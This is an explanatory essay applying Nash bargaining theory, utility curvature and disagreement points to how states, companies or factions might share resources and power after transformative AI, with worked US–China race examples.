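# Dividing power and resources after transformative AI: bargaining models and the case for dispersed control

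## The bargaining problem and where concavity enters it

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. Unions and employers face one over wages, and states face one over trade. Economists have had a general mathematical treatment of such problems since 1950. Some writers on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence now apply it to the division of resources and control after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Here the parties might be states, companies, political factions, individuals or AI systems.

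Whether such parties do better by sharing or fighting depends largely on concavity. A curve is concave if it flattens as it rises, so each further unit adds less than the one before. Concavity can enter a bargaining model in three places, and a conclusion that follows from one may not follow from the others.

### A race and a compromise

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013, last revised 2018), Tomasik imagines a future in which two ideologies compete for control. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. Both are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly whatever a human mind can do, and the winner will be able to impose its values on everything within reach. Each side has an even chance of winning,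 so if victory is worth 100 to each and defeat 0, each expects 50 from the race.

Now suppose the two sides negotiate instead of racing. The welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals do not need. They also offer to keep some of every kind for the sake of diversity, and to add robot animals and simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik assumes that each side would find this about 60% as good as complete victory. The exact figure can vary, since both sides do better than in the race as long as each values the deal at more than 50% of complete victory.

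Each outcome the two sides could bring about together is a point on a graph, with the welfarists' value on one axis and the ecologists' on the other. These points make up the feasible set. Its outer edge, where neither side can gain unless the other loses, is the Pareto frontier. The disagreement point is what each side expects if they make no deal, here (50, 50). Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, formally defines a two-party bargaining problem as a feasible set and a disagreement point.

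Tomasik illustrates the frontier with the equation E = 100 − W²/100, where W is the welfarists' value and E the ecologists'. When W is 60, E is 64, so the 60–60 compromise lies slightly inside the frontier, and the ecologists could gain four points without the welfarists losing any. On this curve, both sides prefer a deal to the race wherever W is between 50 and about 70.7. They still disagree about which of these deals to choose, because the welfarists want W as high as possible and the ecologists want it as low as possible.

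### Utility, gambles and certainty equivalents

The "value" in this story is what economists call utility, a number that represents how much a party wants an outcome. Expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of 100 or 0 has an expected utility of 50. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took this idea from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, outcomes can be assigned utilities so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The scale is arbitrary, as it is with temperature. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten, or adding seven to them, doesn't change the preferences they describe.

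Curvature is a property of utility as a function of some amount, say x units of resources out of 100. Utility is concave if each further unit is worth less than the last. With utility √x, for example, 25 units give 5 and 100 give only 10. Utility is linear if every unit is worth the same, so 50 units are half as good as 100. It is convex if each further unit is worth more than the last, as with x², where 50 units give 2,500 and 100 give 10,000. Tomasik gives the example of a convex agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. This agent would rather have an even chance of getting all the matter in reach than be sure of getting half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, though he gives no evidence.

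For each kind of party, the certainty equivalent of a coin toss for all 100 units or nothing is the guaranteed amount that the party values as much as the toss.

| Utility of x units | Average utility of the toss | Utility of 50 units for sure | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 5 | 7.07 | 25 units |
| x (linear) | 50 | 50 | 50 units |
| x² (convex) | 5,000 | 2,500 | 70.7 units |

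The concave party would accept any guaranteed amount above 25 units instead of the toss. This is risk aversion, which is equivalent to concave utility for a party that maximises expected utility. The general rule behind the table is Jensen's inequality. If a function is concave, its value at the average of its inputs is at least as high as the average of its values at those inputs. In the top row, √50 is 7.07, while the average of √0 and √100 is 5. The inequality is reversed for a convex function, and the two sides are equal for a linear one.

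If two parties with utility √x face this toss against each other, each needs 25 units from a deal to be as well off as with the toss, which leaves a surplus of 50 out of the 100 to divide. Two linear parties need 50 each, so there is no surplus. Two convex parties need 70.7 each, or about 141 units in all, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

The surplus can be enormous when the prize is large. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China have even odds of winning. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would be left with 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. Using base-10 logarithms, the winner's utility is 4 and the loser's is 0. The average is 2, so the gamble is worth the same to each power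 as a sure 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. Giving each its certainty equivalent of 100 units leaves a surplus of 9,800.

### Nash's solution

Nash wanted a rule that picks one deal from the many acceptable ones. He idealised heavily to get it. His bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and each knows the other's preferences in full, a condition that two governments racing in secret would hardly meet. He then wrote down conditions that any reasonable rule should satisfy. In the form now usual there are four:

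- The parties never settle on a deal when another would make both of them better off.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same gain.
- The scale on which one writes a party's utility makes no difference to the deal.
- Striking out some of the possible deals makes no difference, as long as the one they would have chosen is still there.

Nash numbered only three of these as conditions on the solution. The one about scale he had already built into his account of utility. Together they leave a single rule, the Nash solution: choose the feasible deal that maximises

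(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the deal and d₁ and d₂ their utilities at the disagreement point. Each bracket is one party's gain from dealing.

A short proof shows that Nash's conditions select the deal with the largest product of gains, a rule that can otherwise look arbitrary. Nash sets both utilities to zero at the disagreement point, finds the deal with the largest product, and rescales the utilities so that this deal sits at (1, 1). No feasible deal can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, some mixture of that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which contradicts (1, 1) being the maximum. So the feasible set fits inside a larger, symmetrical set that has the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 as its edge. In the larger set, symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1). By the last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing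 the extra deals does not change the choice.

The solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, so on a smooth frontier, a small change from it that raises one party's gain by 1% lowers the other's by 1%. Percentages do not depend on units, so the rule needs no common scale for comparing the two parties' utilities.

The simplest case is two identical parties who share 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. With linear utility, the product of their gains is x(100 − x), which equals 2,500 − (x − 50)² and is largest at x = 50. With utility √x, the product is the square root of the same expression, so each party again gets 50. If failure instead leads to a race that gives each party a 50% chance of winning all 100 units, the square-root parties still split evenly, and each gains about 2.07 in utility over the 5 it could expect from racing. The linear parties can also split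 evenly, but they gain nothing over racing. Concavity therefore affects how much identical parties gain from an even split, but doesn't change the split itself.

Tomasik's frontier is slightly asymmetric, so even at equal odds the Nash solution gives the welfarists about 60.8 and the ecologists about 63.1. He also works through a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, which moves the disagreement point to 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists. By trying values along the curve, he finds the largest product of gains near 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists; calculus gives 33.3 and 88.9. The welfarists still gain from the deal, but they end up far behind the ecologists, although only the odds of winning a fight have changed. Tomasik accepts this consequence and says that compromise is "necessarily weighted by power".

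Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that different axioms give different rules, but these rules also start from a feasible set and a disagreement point.

### Three kinds of concavity

The curvature of a party's utility in its own share determines whether the party would trade a chance of getting everything for a guaranteed part, and how small a part it would accept. This curvature is a property of that party alone, so one can know it for China or a company without knowing anything about the other side.

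The shape of the Pareto frontier depends on both parties, and it determines whether any deal is better than the race for both of them. Concave utility functions can make the frontier concave. For example, if two parties divide 100 units of a resource and each gets utility √x from x units, their utilities satisfy u₁² + u₂² = 100, and the frontier is a quarter circle that bulges away from the disagreement point.

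But a frontier can also bulge outward because the parties value goods differently, even if neither has concave utility. In Nash's own worked example, Bill and Jack own nine small goods between them. Each man's utility is the sum of the values he places on the goods he holds, so there is no diminishing marginal utility. The pen, which Jack owns, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. In the Nash solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for the pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

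Tomasik applies the same idea to AI by imagining a race between one faction that wants as much flourishing life as possible and another that wants as many paperclips as possible, the stock example of a pointless goal. The paperclip faction needs planets for their iron and carbon, and the other needs stars to power its simulations. Even if both are indifferent to risk, they can gain by trading planets for stars. But if the first faction wanted staples instead, both needed the same materials, and neither had any use for the other's product, two factions indifferent to risk would have no strict gain from compromise, as Tomasik concedes in a footnote. If their odds of winning were two to one, a sure split of two thirds to one third would be worth exactly as much to each as the race.

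One cannot tell from the frontier alone which kind of concavity produced it. Tomasik attributes the curve E = 100 − W²/100 to the welfarists' freedom to choose the methods that harm the ecologists least, and to diminishing returns to control on both sides. The same curve also results if the two sides divide 100 units of one resource, the ecologists have linear utility, and the welfarists have square-root utility scaled to run from 0 to 100. Predicting how the parties would respond to a larger prize or a new kind of resource requires knowing which explanation is true.

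Nash counts a coin toss between two deals as a deal too, so the frontier can be straight or bulge outwards but can never bend inwards. If two parties have utility x², rescaled so that winning everything is worth 100, an even split gives each of them 25, while an even chance of winning everything gives each of them 50. They will not share the prize, but if the race would waste resources or risk disaster, both do better to draw lots for all of it, provided the loser will then stand aside.

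The remaining kind of concavity concerns how an outside judge, such as a philosopher or an ordinary citizen, ranks different ways of sharing power between two parties. The judge's valuation is concave if it ranks an even division above a coin toss over which party takes everything. Whether anyone should want power to be dispersed, apart from what the powerful want for themselves, depends on this concavity. Forethought gives impartial reasons of this sort for a deal between the United States and China. It argues that a single autocrat could enforce parochial values that nobody could escape, while two systems allow comparison and moral trade, in which parties with different moral views make an exchange that each thinks improves the world.

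A judge may care more or less than the parties do about reaching a deal. The paperclip and staple factions are indifferent between splitting the universe and racing for it, but a judge might care a great deal which they do. Two dictators with sharply diminishing returns to territory might gladly divide the world between them, but a judge who counts everyone else might see little to like in the deal.

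### Why advanced AI invites the model

One reason to plot the frontier here, though countries and companies routinely bargain without doing so, is the amount at stake. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that cheap human-level machine intelligence could raise world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years. It describes an economy in which 5% of output would pay every person $40,000 a year and also provide futuristic health care. The cash alone implies an economy more than fifty times the size of today's. The paper assumes superintelligence and does not argue that it will come. If it does, any party with diminishing returns could get nearly all it wants from a small fraction of the total, which is when a sure share is worth most compared with a gamble.

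Power today is uneven but spread out. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1%. An AI race could concentrate power much further. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that the first project to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take control of nearly everything. That project might, for instance, automate almost the whole economy and disarm every other military without bloodshed. A report from RAND, the American policy research institute, describes a slower route to a similar end, in which the returns from an early lead in AGI extend that lead until rivals can no longer catch up. The likelihood of these outcomes is disputed. Bostrom and colleagues claim only that extreme concentration is more likely in an AI transition than under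 familiar conditions. The model therefore assumes a winner-takes-all race, and if that assumption is wrong, the disagreement point is different.

The insurance argument depends on the fact that nobody yet knows who would win. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes, but not after. Similarly, two powers that each see an even chance of total defeat have reason to insure each other, but a power that has already pulled ahead has much less reason to. Forethought infers that such deals have to be made early, while the outcome is still uncertain.

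All this assumes that the parties have concave utility in power as well as in wealth. Bostrom and colleagues think most individuals do because, they say, most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of none. That is plausible for a person deciding about her own life, but much less obvious for a government, or for a movement whose aims grow with its resources.

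## Describing what each party wants

In Forethought's example, the United States and China have logarithmic utility, and a deal between them leaves a surplus of 9,800 units. With linear utility, the same deal would leave no surplus. Because the choice of utility function affects the result this much, a modeller needs a reason for the function chosen for each party.

### One gamble, five functions

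The gamble in that example was an even chance of 10,000 units or 1. With square-root utility, the outcomes are worth 100 and 1, the average is 50.5, and the certainty equivalent is 50.5², or about 2,550 units. The table gives the certainty equivalent for five utility functions, where r is the number of units a party holds. The last column is for two parties of the same kind racing each other, and shows roughly what remains of 10,000 units once each has received its certainty equivalent.

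| Utility of r units | Certainty equivalent | Remainder for two such parties |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded: 1 − exp(−r/100) | 70 | 9,860 |
| Logarithmic: log r | 100 | 9,800 |
| Square root: √r | 2,550 | 4,900 |
| Linear: r | 5,000 | 0 |
| Quadratic (convex): r² | 7,071 | 4,142 too few |

Logarithmic utility suits a party that cares about proportional changes in what it controls, and Forethought adopts it by supposing that each power cares about the order of magnitude of its holdings. But the logarithm falls without limit as r approaches zero, so the result depends heavily on what the loser keeps. If the loser keeps a hundredth of a unit instead of 1, the certainty equivalent falls from 100 to 10. If the loser keeps nothing, a logarithmic party would accept any positive amount rather than race.

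Square-root utility avoids this problem. A party with this utility that could lose everything would still want 2,500 units, almost as many as before. It never runs out of uses for resources, but it needs four times as many to be twice as well off. There is little reason to choose that exact rate, and the function is mainly useful as a simple case between logarithmic and linear utility.

Bounded utility suits a party whose wants can be met in full. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) imagines somebody for whom things are about as good as they can get so long as she, her family and her friends live good lives and the future isn't abjectly bad. In the table's version, 100 units give 63% of the maximum utility and 500 give more than 99%. The 100 in the formula sets how quickly utility approaches that maximum. Changing it to 1,000 raises the certainty equivalent to about 690, and changing it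 to 10,000 raises it to about 3,800. At a million, the certainty equivalent is about 4,990, which is almost the linear answer.

MacAskill argues that some bounded views are linear in practice. Suppose a party puts a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations. Whatever humanity does will change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so this party would bargain over humanity's resources almost exactly as a linear one does. Whether a bounded party would compromise depends on how large the resources at stake are compared with what would satisfy it.

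Linear utility suits a party that values what happens on each planet independently and adds up the results, so that twice as many equally good planets are twice as good. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, are the usual example. The standard objection is that linear utility leads to fanaticism. MacAskill points out that, on a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future on a cosmic scale, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system. He adds that someone could accept this ranking and still think it wrong to take such gambles. But a party that follows that rule no longer just maximises expected utility, so a standard bargaining model would give wrong predictions about which deals it accepts.

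Tomasik's convex agent, whose utility is quadratic, would compromise only if guaranteed about 71% of everything. Whether it can get that much depends on its rival. A logarithmic rival needs only 100 of the 10,000 units in the table's gamble, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. A square-root rival and the convex agent need about 9,620 units between them, so a deal is just possible. If the rival is linear, the two need more than 12,000 units, so no division will satisfy both.

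Tomasik thinks returns usually diminish because parties can satisfy their most important concerns first. That reasoning fails when a goal can't be partly met. A party that needs 6,000 units to send one ship to another star, and has no use for anything less, would turn down a sure 5,000 for an even chance of 10,000. Control sometimes depends on reaching a threshold too. For example, going from 49% to 51% of the votes on a board usually matters far more than going from 20% to 22%.

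Some parties fit none of the five functions because a function of a single resource cannot describe what they want. For example, people can treat land or a moral principle as sacred. Tomasik notes that offering them money to give it up seems to make them less willing to compromise, although they may give up one sacred thing in exchange for another.

### Evidence from people

*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) measures how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer, using surveys in which people rate their own happiness or life satisfaction. The six surveys provide about 212,000 observations from more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The study includes only people aged 30 to 55, whose income in any one year is a fair guide to what they usually earn.

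Layard and colleagues assumed that the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/y^ρ, where y is household income and ρ (rho) measures the curvature. A ρ of 0 gives linear utility, ½ gives the square root and 1 gives the logarithm. With a ρ of 1, someone on $10,000 a year gets ten times as much from an extra dollar as someone on $100,000. They then estimated the ρ that best fitted the ratings, after allowing for age, sex, education, marital status, employment, country and year.

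The six surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34. The combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.37, so the person on $10,000 gets about 18 times as much from the extra dollar. Results were similar for men and women, and for younger and older people. Respondents might squeeze together the top of the happiness scale, as people do when they rate the length of noises from 1 to 7, which would make income seem to lose its value faster than it does. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this, but correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24.

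These figures measure how happy people are with what they have, but a bargaining model requires data on how they choose between a deal and a gamble. Layard and colleagues deliberately avoided using data on choices, partly because people often mispredict what will make them happy and partly because estimates from risky choices vary so much. They cite a study of game shows in which contestants were nearly indifferent to risk, and a study of insurance purchases that estimated ρ to be above 10.

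Later work has narrowed this range somewhat. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, pooled 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from how people's spending moves with the returns on their savings. They found that published estimates are too high because of publication bias, the tendency for some results to be published more easily than others. After correcting for this, they put average ρ at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Both kinds of evidence suggest that linear utility poorly describes how people treat ordinary sums of money, and that logarithmic utility is, if anything, not curved enough.

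Such estimates are harder to apply to the sums at stake after transformative AI, because small differences in ρ matter more when the possible outcomes are far apart. For an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000, the certainty equivalent is about $70,700 if ρ is 1 and $69,600 if ρ is 1.26. For an even chance of 10,000 units or 1, it is 100 units if ρ is 1 and about 10 if ρ is 1.26. The two ends of the survey estimate's confidence interval give about 21 units and 6. With a ρ of 2, the lowest of the finance figures, a party would accept a sure 2 units instead of the same gamble.

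The surveys can't show which of these answers is right. Layard and colleagues assumed that ρ is the same at every income, and they dropped people whose incomes were unusually high or low for their circumstances, whose data showed no clear pattern. Their U.S. graph stops at incomes of around $150,000. Someone a thousand times richer, in a world with far better technology, might be able to buy things that no respondent could, such as extra centuries of life, and nobody has measured how quickly people would tire of those.

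### Whether wants become linear

A party's curve may also change shape as the party gets richer. Most people want some things for themselves and some for other people or a cause, and they usually get enough for themselves first. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a very rich person will therefore spend most of her resources on whichever want has the most slowly diminishing returns, even if that want is weak.

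MacAskill writes this as U = f(x) + y, where x is what the person spends on herself, f is a concave function and y is what she spends on a cause. Suppose f(x) is 100 times the natural logarithm of x. She does best to spend her first 100 units on herself and everything after that on the cause, so her utility rises in a straight line beyond 100. She would accept a guaranteed 7 units or so in place of an even chance of 50 or 1, just as someone with purely logarithmic utility would. But she would want about 4,820 in place of an even chance of 10,000 or 1, while an economist who had only seen her choose among small gambles would have predicted 100.

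The date of a bargain therefore matters. Forethought observes that if such people bargain now, they might get most of what they want from goods that quickly lose value to them as they get more. Once they are very rich, they will already have those goods, and only a large share will satisfy them.

Insatiable wants can be selfish. Someone might want endless copies of herself living in bliss, galaxies to own as collector's items, or bigger works of art than her rival's. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI could plausibly lead many more people to linear views that give distant times full weight. Saving could also give such views more influence, since people with impartial aims are likely to save more and so own a growing share of the world's wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that the most important decisions may come before this makes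 much difference.

The main evidence on the other side is what people want today. Moorhouse and MacAskill call values on a cosmic scale "very unusual" at present. Few people have any view about what should happen in a distant galaxy, and fewer would give up much on Earth for it. The very rich also don't seem to have turned to causes in the way the argument might lead one to expect. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. MacAskill notes that giving is a larger share of their spending, perhaps 20–50%, because they reinvest most of their income. That reinvestment is hard to interpret, since it could reflect a lasting desire for more wealth or just a lack of anything else worth buying.

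Even a classical utilitarian might have diminishing returns to resources. MacAskill considers one who wants to maximise the chance of creating infinite value. She would try the most promising methods first, so later resources would raise that chance by less. He doubts this settles the matter, because she may want to produce as much infinite value as possible if resources can produce it at all.

No one knows how common linear preferences will be, but Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a rough guess. They suppose that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If all altruists have linear preferences, about one person in ten would have linear preferences. A minority of that size could matter a great deal, because everyone else might be content with a small share of the resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in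 which people with ordinary ideas of utopia take the Milky Way, utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, and both groups get nearly everything they want.

For a deal in the next few years, concave functions are the better choice, because the parties will negotiate over the wants they have now. Linear functions become more plausible the later the deal and the larger the prize. An early deal over a very large prize is harder to handle, because parties may give up, for little in return, what they later come to value. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money. Their choices reflected their need for cash that year far more than what the assets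 would be worth to them later.

MacAskill also thinks most people probably have no ranking of possible futures that a numerical value function could represent. If he is right, all five functions are at best approximations, even for a single person.

### States and companies

A state has no wants apart from those of the people in it, so a modeller who gives it a utility function also has to decide whose preferences the function represents. Forethought simply assumes that the United States and China are each averse to risk, though it grants that each side might be unsure how its collective values and decision-making will change.

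A majority's preferences may not correspond to any utility function. For example, a parliament might have three equal factions deciding whether to share power with a rival, delay, or race. The first faction ranks the options in that order. The second prefers delay, then racing, then sharing, and the third prefers racing, then sharing, then delay. A majority therefore prefers sharing to delay, delay to racing, and racing to sharing. No utility function can represent these preferences because they form a cycle.

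Adding up the citizens' utilities avoids the circle, but it requires a common scale for comparing them, which Nash's solution was designed to do without. A group may also be less cautious than its typical member, because members can insure each other. In an example from Forethought, Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility, and each has an even chance of getting 100 units or 10. Annie values her gamble as much as a certain 55 units, and Bob values his as much as a certain 31.6. If Bob pays Annie 30 units when things go well and she pays him 8 when they go badly, these values rise to 66 for her and about 35.5 for him. Together, they now value their prospects at 101.5 units instead of 86.6, close to their combined average payout of 110. A country with a few people like Annie and good insurance markets could therefore tolerate much more risk than a survey of its citizens would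 suggest.

In practice, leaders decide, and they face risks of their own. Suppose that every citizen has logarithmic utility and would rather have any guaranteed share above 100 units than race for 10,000. Their president cares only about staying in office, and she will lose it if she secures less than 6,000. A guaranteed 5,000 would end her career, while the race gives her an even chance of saving it, so she races. If voters would instead forgive any deal but not a defeat, she would accept 50 units, even though the citizens would rather race. Her choice changes because the threat to her job changes, while her attitude to risk stays the same.

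Companies also differ in how willing they are to gamble. Suppose a founder has logarithmic utility and owns nothing but her company, which has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or 1. She would exchange it for a sure 100. An investor with the same utility function and a million units of other wealth would want about 4,990, because losing would barely affect him. A board acting for such investors might therefore race where the founder would share. But this assumes the investor would keep his other wealth if the company lost. If a victorious rival would control nearly everything, he could lose the million units too, and would have as much reason as the founder to want a deal.

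## Fixing what happens if there is no deal

As the founder and the investor show, a party's fallback can matter as much to a bargain as its attitude to risk. Suppose two powers, A and B, can divide 100 units in any way they like, and both have linear utility. The product of their gains is largest when A gets

50 + (a − b)/2 units,

where a and b are what A and B would have without a deal. Each gets its fallback plus half of whatever remains. The table applies this rule to four ways in which talks could fail.

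| If talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share of a deal | B's share of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lives off its own territory | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| They race, and A has a 70% chance of winning everything | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| They fight at the same odds, and the war destroys 20% of the total | 56 | 24 | 66 | 34 |
| A carries out a threat that costs it 5 units and costs B 40 | 35 | 0 | 67.5 | 32.5 |

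The two powers' preferences and the 100 units they divide are the same in every row, but A's share varies from 50 to 70. A modeller who picks the wrong row will get the wrong split, however well she has measured those preferences.

### A race for everything

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* describes who might end up in control if one project gained a decisive strategic advantage. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide what rules it will follow, and the most obvious choice is to give the project's board the final say.

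In Forethought's example, the United States and China race for such an advantage. The winner gets 10,000 units, the loser gets 1, and both have logarithmic utility. In the full model, the United States can have any probability p of winning, China wins with probability 1 − p, and both know p.

Winning is worth 4 and losing 0, so the race has an expected utility of 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China. A guaranteed x units is worth log₁₀ x, so the United States is indifferent between x units and the race when log₁₀ x = 4p. Solving for x gives its certainty equivalent, and the same steps give China's:

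United States: 10^(4p)

China: 10^(4(1 − p))

The surplus is 10,000 minus the sum of the two.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

With a 90% chance of winning everything, the United States would still settle for about 40% of the total, because the 10% chance of ending up with a single unit is very bad for a party with logarithmic utility. With a 99% chance, it would want at least 91%, and China would accept about 0.01%. The surplus from a deal is largest at even odds, which is one reason Forethought favours early deals.

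An even split gives each power 5,000 units, worth log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.7. The United States prefers this to racing if its chance of winning, p, is below about 92%, because 4p is then less than 3.7. By the same reasoning, China prefers it if the United States' chance is above about 8%. Between those odds, both would accept an even split, but the favourite would try to get more than half. How much more it would get depends on the bargaining rule.

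Forethought assumes that the two powers agree on the odds. Rivals often don't, but with logarithmic utility both can be very overconfident and still prefer a deal. If each power is 80% sure that it will win, each wants at least 1,585 units, and meeting both demands leaves 68% of the total. Even if each were 92% sure, both would prefer an even split to the race. Powers with linear utility have no such margin, because if each is 60% sure of winning, they want 120% of the total between them.

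### What the loser keeps

The model is much more sensitive to the assumption that the loser keeps only one unit. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of W units or L units is √(W × L). If the winner gets 9,000 units and the loser keeps 1,000, each power wants at least √(9,000 × 1,000), or 3,000 units. Together they want at least 6,000, so the surplus falls from 98% of the total to 40%.

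| Winner gets | Loser keeps | Surplus at even odds | US chance of winning at which both accept an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 98% | 8–92% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 80% | 15–85% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 27–73% |
| 7,500 | 2,500 | 13% | 37–63% |

The two powers may also differ in what they would keep if they lost. Suppose that China would keep 1,000 units, perhaps because it could hide its nuclear missiles better, while the United States would keep only 1. At even odds, the United States would accept as few as 95 units, while China would want at least 3,162. China can demand about 33 times as much even though both powers have the same utility function and the same chance of winning.

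Nobody knows what a loser would keep in practice. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. The loser could probably keep its territory and much of its economy if nuclear deterrence survives, but one unit may be a better estimate if it doesn't.

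Access to the winner's technology could also matter. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggests that middle powers, meaning countries weaker than the United States and China, might be able to keep significant economic and military power indefinitely. He thinks the best way for them to do so is to get access to the most advanced AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. He argues that AI companies would benefit too, since a bigger market means more customers and higher prices.

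A fallback can strengthen a party's position even if it is never used. A Forethought podcast considers whether a US lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, and why that possibility could shape a bargain between the two countries even if no space race happens. An American negotiator who could credibly turn to space would have less to fear if talks broke down, and could hold out for more.

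A small surplus isn't necessarily bad. The powers in the last row of the table have little to gain from a deal because the loser of the race would still control a quarter of everything. A large surplus, like the 98% in Forethought's example, partly reflects how terrible losing would be.

### When fighting destroys part of the prize

A race can be peaceful, but a power that is falling behind might attack before its rival can finish. Open conflict would destroy some of the resources at stake. Forethought's model leaves out this loss, which is the only reason for linear parties to make a deal. If a fight over 10,000 units would destroy 20% of them, the certainty equivalents of two linear powers add up to 8,000, and the surplus from a deal is 2,000 units, or 20%, whatever each side's odds of winning.

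Tomasik gives the example of two evenly matched bull seals about to fight over a harem of 100 cows. If they divided the harem equally, each would get as many cows as it could expect from fighting, and neither would get hurt. Tomasik also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement, roughly in line with each side's chance of winning, to fighting. For parties that value resources linearly, this holds only if fighting causes some loss.

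The damage can also be a risk. If racing makes both sides careless and creates a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, two linear parties have a surplus of 10% to split if they make a deal.

Such costs make little difference to logarithmic parties at even odds, who already strongly prefer sharing to fighting. If a war reduced the winner's prize from 10,000 units to 8,000 and the loser still kept 1, each power's certainty equivalent would fall only from 100 units to 89. Parties with convex utility will share only if war would be destructive enough. For example, two parties with utility r² and even odds of winning everything or nothing will agree to an even split only if fighting would destroy more than about 29% of the total.

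An accurate estimate of war damage therefore matters most when the parties are least averse to risk. If both parties are close to linear, the estimate largely determines whether there is anything to bargain over. Overconfidence also matters, because if war would destroy 20% of the resources, two linear parties will refuse an even split when each is more than 62.5% sure of winning.

### Going separate ways

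Stuart Armstrong's essay *Gains from trade* describes the usual default when negotiations fail in ordinary trade. Each party goes home with the goods it brought, or builds whatever it could have built alone. His example is a meeting between a government that rules a whole galaxy and a slug that may own one leaf. If they can meet only through a regulated wormhole that lets through only safe and simple goods, the default is clearly that the government keeps its galaxy and the slug keeps its leaf. Without the wormhole's restrictions, the government could just take the leaf.

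Peaceful separation is therefore a reasonable disagreement point when neither party can seize or damage what the other has. Johannes Treutlein proves a version of this in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) for players who live in separate universes and whose contributions to one another's utility add up. If their choices are independent, each does best to pursue its own values in its own universe, whatever the others do. The United States and China share a world, so anyone using peaceful separation as the disagreement point between them would have to explain what stops the stronger one from taking more.

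Separation is also different from the situation today. In Forethought's model, each power starts with 10 units, but the calculation of the surplus doesn't use this number. Nash's theory has a single disagreement point, and in a race that point is the gamble. *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) lets the final division depend on both the status quo and the threat point, and drops Nash's symmetry condition. This gives current holdings some influence, which seems realistic, since negotiators often treat what they already have as theirs. The drawback is that it yields a class of solutions instead of Nash's single formula.

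The parties may be able to choose a milder disagreement point before they negotiate shares. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a proposal from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for making AI progress reversible. If the agreement broke down, the parties would destroy the computing power they had built since signing it, returning both sides to roughly the amount they had at the start. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. They could also build the American centres in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war.

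In a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post about Forethought's paper, one reader says that if the United States and China are willing to cooperate on superintelligence, the reader would much prefer them to agree not to build it until there is a broad consensus on how to do so safely. If that agreement held and later talks about sharing resources failed, each country would keep what it had, and nobody would have to race.

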